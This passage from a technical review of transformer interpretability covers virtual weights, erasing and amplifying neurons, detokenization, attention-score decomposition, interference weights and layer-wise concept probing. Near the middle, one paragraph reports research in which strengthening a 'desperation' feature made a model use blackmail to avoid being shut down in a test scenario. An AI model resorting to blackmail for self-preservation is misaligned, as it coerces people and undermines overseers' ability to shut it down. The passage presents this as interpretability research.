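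Suppose the stream has three dimensions, A is in layer 3 with u = (2, 1, 0), and B is in layer 20 with w = (1, 0, −1). The virtual weight is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × (−1) = 2. If A fires at strength 3, it adds (6, 3, 0) to the stream and raises B's total by 6. If the rest of the stream is (0, 0, 3), it lowers B's total by 3, so the total is 3.

Normalisation complicates this a little. Before a layer reads the stream, a common version called LayerNorm subtracts the average of the numbers in it, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each number by a learned constant and adds another. Everything except the division is the same for every input, so Elhage and colleagues fold it into the input weights and the bias. With w′ for the adjusted input weights, the effective virtual weight is

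(w′ · u) / σ

and σ depends on the whole stream, including what A itself wrote.

In the example, the entries of w add up to zero, so subtracting the average makes no difference, and we can leave out the learned constants. The stream is (6, 3, 3), which has a standard deviation σ of about 1.4, so A's contribution shrinks from 6 to about 4.2. If another neuron adds 12 to the second number, σ rises to about 5.1 and A's contribution falls to 1.2, even though B gives that number zero weight. Every term in B's total is divided by the same σ, so A still contributes twice as much as the rest subtracts. But connections into different layers become hard to compare, because each layer has its own σ.

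### Counting the routes

A model with 32 MLP layers has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of an earlier and a later MLP. Only 31 of these pairs, or 6.25%, are neighbours. For n layers the share is 2/n, so it shrinks as models get deeper. A signal from the first MLP can reach the last one directly or through any selection of the 30 in between, which makes 2³⁰ routes, or about a billion, before we count attention. These counts cover only what the architecture allows. A trained model could still pass most of its information through the 31 connections between neighbouring MLPs.

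The word "adjacent" is also ambiguous. The attention part of layer 20 sits between the MLP of layer 19 and the MLP of layer 20, so no two MLPs are strictly adjacent. If we count attention and MLP parts as separate steps, a 32-layer model has 64 steps and 2,016 pairs, of which 63 (about 3%) are neighbours, and an MLP's nearest source is always the attention part of its own layer. Counting that source as adjacent would overstate the support for the adjacent-layer account, because attention can bring in information that layer 2 wrote at another word. It seems best to treat attention in the same layer as a separate category, and then ask which layer wrote the information it brought in.

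### Features that persist, grow or disappear

A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Suppose layer 10 has a neuron E with input weights (0.4, 0.2, 0) and output weights (−2, −1, 0). After A has added (6, 3, 0), E's total is 2.4 + 0.6 = 3, so it fires at strength 3 and adds (−6, −3, 0), which removes everything A wrote. B now gets no net input from A. The direct virtual weight between them is still 2, but the route from A through E to B carries 1 × (−2) = −2 and cancels it. If E's output weights were (1, 0.5, 0) instead, E would strengthen A's signal by half.

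Elhage and colleagues had seen hints of neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and suggested that they free up space in the crowded residual stream. Kearney (2023) came across them by chance in an MIT master's thesis, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*. Kearney compared the output weights of every neuron in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J, two language models, with the input weights of every other neuron, and expected the best matches to lie in the next few layers, roughly as one would expect from the adjacent-layer account.

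For most layers, the best matches were in the same layer. These can't be connections, because a layer's neurons read the stream before any of them has written to it. Instead, many neurons had output weights that lined up with their own input weights, in either the same direction ("preserve" neurons) or the opposite one ("erase" neurons). Kearney then ran ordinary text through GPT-2 and looked at a few neurons of each kind in an early layer. Along an erase neuron's direction, the MLP's output was only loosely related to what had been there before, and removing the neuron made the relation much stronger. Removing a preserve neuron made the relation vanish or even reverse. This is decent evidence that the neurons behave as expected from their weights, but Kearney picked them from the layer that seemed to have the most neurons of these kinds and didn't test whether the model's predictions depend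 on them.

Newer models mostly use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights. One set produces a weighted sum of the inputs, as in an ordinary neuron. This sum is multiplied by a gate, which is close to zero unless the weighted sum from the other set is positive. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares input and output weights in 12 such models. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they also read, with a cosine above 0.5 or below -0.5, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. More than 80% of these neurons amplify what they read along a direction when the gate is open. In all 12 models, neurons in the early-middle layers typically strengthen what they read, while those in the last layers typically weaken it.

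That pattern doesn't match GPT-2, where earlier researchers found the weakening neurons mostly in early layers, so Kearney's examples may be weak evidence about current models. Gerstner and Schütze also relied on weights and a few case studies, without ablations. Weights alone don't show what a neuron does on every input. Judging by its weights, one neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B should weaken the prediction "again", but it reinforces that prediction when "again" is only weakly present, because its gate is then slightly negative.

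The strengthening neurons matter more for the adjacent-layer account than the erasing ones. If layer 5 creates a feature and layer 12 amplifies it, someone tracing the feature back from layer 13 will find a strong contribution from layer 12 and may mistake it for the feature's origin. Amplifying a feature is also hard to distinguish from creating one. The cosines are rarely close to 1, so these neurons add something related to what they read rather than an exact copy. In principle, a neuron that reads "Ireland" could write something closer to "Dublin".

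### Ingredients from other words

So far A and B have been at the same position in the text. To connect different positions, an attention head gives each earlier position a score, turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and brings in a mixture of what it finds at those positions, after multiplying it by a fixed matrix M. If A fires at strength a at an earlier word and the head gives that word attention weight α, B's total at the present word rises by

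α a (w · M u)

Two neurons therefore have one virtual weight for their direct connection and another for each head that could carry the signal. Elhage and colleagues compare this with image networks, where two neurons have a grid of weights, one for each relative position. But the attention weight α depends on the text, so a connection through a head can be active in one sentence and inactive in another.

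Words split into several tokens show why a model needs to move information between positions. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. If the model has a feature for the whole word, it must combine information from all four tokens, and the last token is the first position where all of that information is available. Researchers call this process detokenization.

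Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether Llama-2-7B's activations distinguish words from nonwords. They made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words while keeping endings at the end, and trained a simple classifier on the activations at the last piece. Accuracy was near chance in the first layers, climbed between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. At the second-to-last piece, accuracy reached only 61%, so the classifier was not relying only on which pieces often occur together.

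Kaplan and colleagues also split words that normally have a token of their own, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the activations at "ts" came to resemble the embedding of "cats" more than any other token's. This happened for more than 80% of words in layer 15, and for 93% in at least one layer. Words that are always split have no embedding to compare with, so the researchers copied the activations from the last piece into a new prompt, in which they asked the model to repeat a word. The model produced the right word 64% of the time with activations from the best layers, but for about 23% of words it failed with activations from every layer.

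To find out where the whole word comes from, researchers removed the MLP outputs that already resembled it, which occurred in about 5% of layers. For words like "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", recognition at the last piece fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. This test is somewhat circular, since they removed the outputs that resembled the word they then searched for. To avoid this problem, they ran a second test in which they split the names of countries and asked for the capitals. Removing random MLP outputs lowered accuracy from 88% to 74%, but removing those that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%.

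As a model forms a representation of a whole word, information about the word's pieces seems to fade. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on two Llama models to identify the current token and the tokens before it. At most positions, the probes did well in early layers and got worse only gradually. At the last token of a split word or a name such as "Star Wars", their accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers, even for the current token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces information about the pieces with a representation of the whole. The probes could also fail because the information has moved to directions they weren't trained to read, and nobody has tied the drop to the erasing neurons described above. The drop is also a poor way to identify individual words. The word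 list they extracted from Llama-2-7B using it contained fewer than 2% of the split words in the text.

### Which part does the work

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that the last piece of a word attends strongly to the earlier pieces in the first two or three layers and very little after that. They proposed that attention gathers the pieces and the MLPs then supply the word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps by comparing pairs of artificially split words in Llama-2-7B. They scored each split by how closely the late activations at its last piece matched those for the unsplit word. "Po" + "or" scored 0.91 against "poor", while "err" + "or" scored only 0.48 against "error".

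Since these two words share their last piece, any difference at that position must come from the first piece through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output of the model's second layer from a successful run into a failed one, so that the run with "err" + "or" received the signal from "po". Across more than 6,000 such pairs, this moved the result 53% of the way to the word from the other run (here, "poor"). For pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output moved the result only 1% of the way, while copying the same layer's MLP output moved it 53%.

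Attention brings in information, and the MLP of the same layer combines it with the word piece already there, much as in the toy example of "The parents". The attention output barely resembles the finished word. For the three most important heads, its average cosine similarity with the word's embedding is only 0.05. This route matters far less for ordinary phrases. Swapping the attention output between phrases like "the cat" and "a cat" closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

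Busigin and Pinter also scaled the MLP's output up and down and found that the match with the whole word changed smoothly. They concluded that the MLP does not look the word up in a discrete store. This doesn't follow, because scaling the result of a lookup would also give a smooth curve. Their experiments also provide little evidence about how many layers can separate a feature from its ingredients, because the second layer has only one layer below it.

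In words split into six pieces, the process is mostly complete by the seventh layer, compared with the third for words split into two. Each middle piece relays information from the first piece over two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the piece before it. This looks like layer-by-layer construction in which each step also moves along the word. The middle pieces are partly redundant, since disrupting all of them at once does more damage than the separate disruptions added together.

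The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, though at different depths. Models that encode relative token positions with rotary encoding needed one to five layers, while models that learn an embedding for each absolute position needed five to ten. However, the tested words all have a single-token form, because the method needs one for comparison. Rare words and names, which models have to assemble from several tokens in practice, remain untested.

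Once the last token of a word represents the whole word, attention can copy that concept to other positions. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that attend to the last token of a word and copy the word as a unit, alongside heads that copy one token at a time. When they replaced the outputs of the whole-word heads in Llama-2-7B with averages, the model got worse at translating words and finding synonyms but could still copy nonsense. Doing the same to the token-copying heads ruined nonsense copying but spared translation. With 32 of the token-copying heads disabled, the model paraphrased sentences that it should have repeated word for word. A layer that receives a copied concept doesn't build it from anything in the layer below, because earlier layers already built it at another word.

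### Why a head attends where it does

Explaining a feature that arrives by attention also means explaining why the head looked at that word. The score between the present position and an earlier one is x · Q y, where x and y are the (normalised) streams at the two positions and Q is a fixed matrix for each head. If x is a sum of features with strengths f_i and directions d_i, and y a sum with strengths g_j and directions e_j, the score splits into one term for each pair:

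score = sum over all pairs of f_i g_j (d_i · Q e_j)

The bracket depends only on the weights, like a virtual weight. But each term multiplies the bracket by the strengths of two features, so it contributes only when both are present.

The first layer's only inputs are token and position embeddings, so one can read the token pairs from the weights without running the model. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) does this for GPT-2. When the present token is "iens", one head gives its highest token score, out of 50,257 candidates, to "sap" and its second highest to "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Other terms in the head's score favour nearby positions, so the head tends to find the right piece just before the present one. Normalisation also draws attention to the first token, because the embedding of the first position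 has an unusually large variance, and dividing by it pulls that position's negative score up towards zero.

In deeper layers, we need a dictionary of features to split attention scores. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used sparse autoencoders to do this in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model follows with "Sally". Early attention heads connect "first name" features at "Sally" with "title before a name" features at the first "Aunt", and mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Later heads at the second "Aunt" attend to names in general and names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the scores of these later heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

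Attention can also create a concept rather than just move one. Kamath and colleagues found that when a model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour word to "banana" if the two fit together, and write a feature for plausible properties. Other heads do so if the two clash, and write a feature for discordant statements. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' attention scores was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear sign that the model recalls the colour of a banana and compares it with the one in the question. Because the attention score combines features at two different words, a search through MLP neurons for an AND of "banana" and "yellow" might find nothing.

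Other recent work explains attention by a small number of matching directions. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for low-dimensional features that one part of a model writes and an attention head later reads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* reports that attention scores are high when features on the two sides line up within a small subspace. A score only partly explains attention, because positions compete and a word may receive attention because the others scored badly. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find such cases. They also had to alter roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to change the model's behaviour in the Aunt Sally example, possibly because later heads compensate when earlier ones fail.

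A single head may not be the right unit for describing attention. In preliminary work on an 18-layer model, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained a tool that describes attention with sparse features. When each feature could use only one head, the tool usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. A single dictionary of features covering attention in layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries, which suggests that the two layers share some of their features.

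Every connection in the graphs that Kamath and colleagues draw joins features in neighbouring layers because of their method, so this pattern is not evidence for the adjacent-layer account. The number of paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between two features, so they placed a dictionary at every layer and measured only one-layer steps. A feature that merely stays in the stream from layer 5 to layer 15 therefore appears as a chain of ten connections.

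## Reading feature connections from the weights

If a layer builds its features from earlier ones, its weights should show which ones it uses. This worked for the car detector in InceptionV1, where researchers could find the window and wheel features in the weights from the previous layer. The equivalent in a transformer is the virtual weight, which connects any two components that share the residual stream. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) calculated virtual weights between transcoder features. These weights are the same for every input, but many of the largest connect unrelated features, so sorting a feature's incoming weights by size doesn't reliably show which earlier features it is built from.

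### Why unrelated features are connected

Elhage and colleagues found a network that shows this problem, in which five features form a pentagon in two dimensions. The network only had to output each feature unchanged. If every feature had its own dimension, the five weights from each feature to itself would be 1 and the other 20 would be 0. In two dimensions, the virtual weights are the cosines of the angles between the feature arrows, so ten of those 20 are 0.31 and the other ten are −0.81.

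Interference weights are virtual weights that are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour and exist only because the model represents more features than it has dimensions. Some are nearly as large as the useful weights.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap can also be useful. When features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that their overlap strengthens the correct reading. For example, if "beach" and "sea" usually appear in the same texts, a positive weight between them makes each easier to detect. Networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, group related features into clusters that overlap in this way. An unexpected connection between two related features may therefore well serve a function.

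### Two definitions of interference

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, studies the same kind of network with 100 features, each present 2% of the time, in 20 dimensions. Only 100 of its 10,000 virtual weights serve a purpose. The note gives two ways to identify which part of the rest is interference.

One definition compares each weight with the ideal weight, which the model would have if it weren't short of dimensions:

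observed weight = ideal weight + interference weight

The other definition counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The two definitions can give different results. Suppose two features should have a connection of 0.5, but crowding has reduced it to 0.3. Under the first definition, the connection contains −0.2 of interference, while under the second it is a real weight because removing it would raise the loss.

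Both definitions take a lot of compute to apply to a large model. The naive way to find the ideal weights is to train a separate weight for every pair of features, and a model may have tens of millions of features. The second definition requires one ablation per pair, though researchers could at least run the ablations for a small sample of pairs.

Olah and colleagues trained the network twice from different random starting points. The 100 real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other, as one would expect if interference is an accident of how a particular network packed its features. They also trained networks on two groups of 100 features, where features from different groups never occurred together. Weights between the groups varied more than weights within them, and some were very large and negative. Presumably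 these connections don't increase the loss, so training doesn't shrink them.

In the simple network, a size cutoff might still separate real weights from interference. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a random set of connections of different strengths for the network to imitate. The real weights and the interference overlapped in size, as the team had seen in an earlier language model, so no cutoff would separate them. But the team could produce a realistic overlap only in networks that had not finished training, so the result is weaker evidence about fully trained models than it first seems.

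Interference weights are still part of what the network computes. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Whether to leave them out of an explanation depends on the explanation's purpose, and Olah and colleagues are not fully convinced that safety research can ignore them.

### Every connection in a small language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a transformer trained on real text and code. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalisation, so every virtual weight is a fixed product of matrices. They described the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, because neurons are often polysemantic, and kept the transcoder's errors as a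 separate correction.

The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Its inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions. Writing out every connection between inputs, features and logits gives six families of virtual weights:

| Connection | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to logit | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position to MLP feature | 21.0 million |
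| MLP feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Token or position, through one of four attention heads, to logit | 83.9 million |
| Token or position, through one of four attention heads, to MLP feature | 83.9 million |
| Pair of tokens or positions to attention score, in four heads | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million connections in total, but 2.9 million numbers determine all of them, so training can't set each one independently. For example, the 16.8 million direct weights from tokens to logits, excluding positions, come from two matrices with about a million entries each. Changing an entry to improve one connection also changes thousands of others.

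The model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text and measured in nats. A probability of 37% (1/e) gives a loss of one nat, and guessing evenly among all 4,096 tokens gives a loss of ln 4,096, or about 8.32 nats. The trained model's loss on new text is 3.38 nats, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 29 tokens. If the loss rises by 0.01 nats, the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 1% of its value, and a rise of 0.1 nats lowers it by about 10%.

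Turner and colleagues then gave every weight a score for effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. They estimated the KL divergence between the probabilities with and without the weight. For a weight w that acts directly on a logit, with s for the activation of its source and p for the probability of the target token, the estimate is

effectiveness = ½ × average of (s w)² p (1 − p)

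A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. With s = 1, a weight of 0.6 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 0.0000018. A weight of 0.2 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.0032, which is nearly 1,800 times as high.

Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when researchers remove the weight. It is positive if the loss rises, which means that the weight was useful, and negative if the loss falls. For a weight to a logit, the change at one position is

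ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−s w))) + (s w if the target token is the correct one, otherwise 0)

If w is positive, the logarithm is negative, because removing the weight frees probability for other tokens. Only the last term can make a positive weight helpful, and it applies only when the target token is the actual next token.

### A weight that can only do harm

One training text contains the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model should predict "E" after "IN". Three routes contribute to its prediction. The highest-scoring continuation is " Mrs" for the direct route from the current token and position, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the MLP. The model still predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that scores fairly highly on all three routes.

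The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so the last term of the helpfulness formula never applies and the weight can only do harm. It remained after training because other contributions push "utions" so far down that the weight hardly changes the probabilities. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the best weights from the same token. When Turner and colleagues sorted by effectiveness, capital-letter continuations replaced "utions" at the top, with "T" first and "E" second.

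Both ends of this connection, "IN" and "utions", are entries in the model's vocabulary, so neither depends on anyone's choice of features. Strange weights between transcoder features, by contrast, could be the result of a bad transcoder.

Large weights can be very helpful. For example, the largest weights from a feature that responds to Chinese text go to bytes that begin Chinese characters. But the largest weights from a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages misleadingly go to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves these down, but some harmful weights stay near the top.

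A feature that detects line breaks, mainly in lists of declarations in computer code, shows most clearly how large input weights can misrepresent what activates a feature. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. The remainder acts as a nearly constant bias and supplies at most about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature. A list of the largest positive weights would wrongly suggest that the feature counts how far the text has gone, and it would omit the line-break token, whose direct weight is small.

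Inhibition makes the feature selective for line breaks. Line breaks and other whitespace tokens both attend to pieces of code such as "public" and ");", and the feature receives about the same amount of input through attention in both cases. Strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens then keep the feature mostly off at those tokens. Sorting by effectiveness brought these negative weights to the top.

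### How many connections matter

Turner and colleagues removed weights starting with the least effective. Removing 45% of them raised the loss by only 0.00015 nats, removing 70% raised it by 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing weights by size worked much worse. When only 1% of the weights remained, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, performance had suffered badly.

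They measured helpfulness on samples because a reliable value can take a billion tokens. A single weight typically helps at some positions and hurts at others. In every family, the most effective weights were all helpful, and the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle range of effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. The first figure means little on its own, because measurement noise around zero would give about 44%. But when Turner and colleagues counted only weights whose confidence intervals excluded zero, tens of percent were still clearly helpful. That is tens of millions of weights, many more than the model's 2.9 million parameters. They estimate that 90% of the total helpfulness comes from 2.43% of the weights,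 which is still about eight million connections for a single layer.

So removing interference is not enough to make the model readable. Turner and colleagues suspect that they described the model in the wrong units. It might follow a simple rule about languages or parts of speech that takes thousands of separate weights to express token by token. Some of their transcoder features were also still polysemantic. The model also has only one layer, so none of its 331 million weights connects an MLP feature in one layer to an MLP feature in the next, the kind of connection the adjacent-layer account describes.

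### Correcting weights with co-activation

In larger models, researchers need something cheaper than helpfulness. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, as Turner and colleagues recall from earlier work at Anthropic, many virtual weights join features that are never active together in millions of tokens. A positive weight of this kind can hardly be what turns the later feature on. Anthropic's researchers therefore multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. With a_s and a_t for the two activations, the result is

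TWERA = virtual weight × average(a_s a_t) / average(a_t)

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. If the virtual weight is 5 but the features never fire together, TWERA is 0. If the virtual weight is 0.5 but the source has an average strength of 4 when the target is active, TWERA is 2. In their toy model, Olah and colleagues compared measures of this kind, which take little compute, with the true effect on the loss. The results looked promising as long as missing an unimportant weight was penalized only slightly.

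TWERA can miss inhibitory connections. If one feature always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, so the correction removes the weight that explains why the second feature stays off. For the line-break detector, that would hide much of how it works.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object in *Circuit Insights* that TWERA often differs substantially from the virtual weights, so the result depends on the dataset used to compute the statistics. The objection is fair if the goal is to read a model from its weights alone. But helpfulness also depends on data, because it is an average over the training data. For example, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is useless only because of what that data contains. It may be better to use text that resembles the training data and to report which text was used.

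WeightLens starts from the unusually large weights among those feeding into a feature. It uses them to propose tokens that might activate the feature, runs the model on each token alone, and keeps those that activate it. At least one token passed this test for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma and Llama, the method is least successful in the middle layers, where many features respond only in particular contexts.

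One Gemma feature in layer 20 responds to the word "all". The tokens with the largest direct weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it. On an actual prompt, the biggest contributions come from the embedding of "all" and from a feature in layer 18 that also detects "all". The weights clearly show the connection from the layer 18 feature.

The check can also reject connections that may be real. A layer-3 feature for code that draws charts has a strong connection from a layer-2 feature that responds to "plots" and "plotted". The connection makes sense, but "plots" alone does not activate the later feature. The later feature may need both the word and a code context, or the connection may be interference. Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

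### Predicting what a feature does

Connections also help researchers work out what a feature causes. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner compared two features that were both active when a model answered "Green" to a question about the colour of grass. Both features respond to text about green and raise the scores of green-related words. But suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

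The later features they connect to, ranked by TWERA, explain the difference. The first feature connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The second connects to features for hex codes, which specify colours as strings of digits and letters. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

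They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, changing the activation of only one feature would change the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Adding the words each feature directly promotes improved the score to 0.446, while adding the downstream connections instead improved it to 0.381. With all three, it scored 0.355.

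The improvement is modest and comes from only ten groups. The comparison also had no condition with raw virtual weights or co-activation alone, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed.

Goel and colleagues tested several features related to desperation in a scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and it was also the only one that made the model use blackmail when the researchers strengthened it.

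### From a large weight to a building block

Another way to make connections easier to read is to train models with fewer of them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) forced most weights to be zero during training and obtained circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those in comparable ordinary models. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* (Drori, 2025) instead restricted the connections between a transcoder's features, with moderately encouraging early results. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results of Gao et al. but gave four lines of evidence that their extraction method can produce small circuits that miss what the model really does.

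Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used a stricter test. They removed one MLP weight at a time, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model describe those places as a short computer program. Restoring the weight only where the description applied had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, while restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The description also had to pass on ten fresh samples of text.

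In two weight-sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed the test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The test shows when a weight matters, but not what it helps compute. A weight that fails isn't necessarily interference, because a useful weight may serve several purposes that no short description covers.

A connection between two features could be tested in a similar way. A large virtual weight is not by itself evidence that one feature builds the other. Neither is finding them active together, because both may respond to the same word. For example, Gemma has two "all" detectors, and the one in layer 18 contributes 8.03 to the one in layer 20, but the embedding of "all" contributes 8.91 directly. To find out whether the later feature depends on the earlier one, researchers would have to remove only the connection between them and leave the earlier feature's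 other effects in place. They would then check on new text whether the later feature still fires on "all" and whether the model's predictions change.

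## Following concepts from one layer to the next

A model's weights show which connections it could use. To find where concepts appear in practice, researchers run the model on many texts and follow a concept through the layers. The simplest measure is readability, which is how accurately a probe (a simple classifier) detects the concept at each layer. If layers build complex features from simpler ones, simple concepts should become readable in earlier layers than the concepts that depend on them.

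### Items, relations and analogies

This is roughly what happens in Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model with 28 layers. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, gave the model very short texts and trained a separate classifier on each layer's activations. For single items, the text was something like "An apple", and the classifier predicted whether the object had a property such as being edible.

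For relations, the text contained two words, such as "church" and "organ", and the classifier predicted whether people consider them related. In a stricter version, the text named an animal and a food, and the classifier predicted whether the animal would eat the food. Bogdan trained it on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse, so a classifier that had only learned to recognise plants would have failed.

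The analogies had four items, as in "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". Bogdan made the hardest invalid analogies by swapping the last two items. Egg and chicken are still related after the swap, so one can spot the mistake only by comparing the two halves of the sentence.

Single items were most readable in layers 2 to 7, relations in layers 8 to 12 and analogies in layers 10 to 15. This order fits the idea that layers build complex concepts from simple ones, although the ranges for relations and analogies overlap in layers 10 to 12. But relations and analogies also need information from several words, which attention has to gather first, so part of the delay may come from this gathering rather than from abstraction.

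Another of Bogdan's experiments supports the same conclusion. Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after each text and trained the classifiers on the activations at the last word of the filler. The classifiers still did better than chance, but now even the properties of single items were most readable in deeper layers. Adding filler doesn't make a property like an apple being edible more abstract, so greater abstraction can't explain the shift to deeper layers.

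In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies peaked twice, in layers 12 to 16 and again in layers 25 to 33. The second peak for relations, 31 to 41% of the way up the network, is close to the small model's only one, at 29 to 43%, so the early peak is surprising. Bogdan offers two speculative explanations. The large model may run two hierarchies in parallel, one for short stretches of text and one for the wider context, or it may revise its first interpretation once the context is available.

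In the later layers of the large model, from about 40 to 70, the relations and analogies were also alternately easy and hard to read from what successive attention layers added to the stream. The layers that were easy to read from were largely the same in every experiment, so neighbouring layers seem to have different functions. This pattern is compatible with a hierarchy, but one wouldn't expect it if each layer only took the previous layer's result one step further.

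The layer at which a concept peaks also depends on how one measures it. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of ten models to predict 58 properties of words, most of them based on human ratings or reaction times. They took each word's activations from the word alone, from the word in a fixed question, or from an average over 50 sentences containing it. They subtracted each classifier's score on shuffled labels to correct for chance performance.

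Words on their own gave sharper and later peaks. With context, the curves were so flat that readability stayed at 80 to 90% of its maximum through much of the network. The exact position of the maximum therefore matters little. The order in which the properties peaked was more stable, with word frequency peaking early and pleasantness later. With the averaged sentences, the orders in any two models had a correlation above 0.30.

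### Narrow concepts before broad ones

Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, used activation patching instead of a classifier. Like Busigin and Pinter with split words, they copied activations from one run of a model into another. One prompt describes a round bread with a hole and ends with the word "bagel", and another asks for the colour of a cherry. They replaced the activations at "cherry" with those at "bagel" from the same layer and measured how much the score of "brown" rose.

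They repeated this for every layer and calculated each word's typical depth as a weighted average of the five layers with the largest effects. Then they averaged these depths over the words that belong to each concept and compared broad concepts with the narrower ones directly below them, such as "dish" with "stew" and "salad". They did this for animals, food and trees in six models. In 12 of the 18 combinations, the narrower concept came first in 61 to 78% of the comparisons.

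The exceptions were large. For trees, the narrower concept came first in only 22% of comparisons in Llama-2-7B but in 89% in Gemma-2-9B. For animals in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the figure was 50%, the same as chance. When Almeida and colleagues instead copied the word's value vector in a single attention head (the information the head can pass on from that word), they found no consistent order across models.

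Patching is better evidence than a classifier's accuracy because it changes what the model predicts. But the typical depth is hard to interpret. If an early layer contains nothing about a bagel except which word it is, copying its activations can still produce "brown", because the remaining layers can compute the colour from the word. The layers where copying works best may therefore not be the layers where the model forms the concept. Patching also doesn't test whether the model uses "stew" to build "dish".

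### The Concept Allocation Zone

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, follows the whole curve of a concept through the network instead of picking the best layer. For each of seven concepts, Henry ran 250 pairs of contrasting texts, for example credible and not credible, through 35 models. At each layer, the separation of the two groups is

S = distance between the groups' average activations / typical spread within the groups

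where the spread is the square root of the average of the two groups' total variances. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the separation for credibility has a small peak at layer 9 and its highest one, 1.17, at layer 45.

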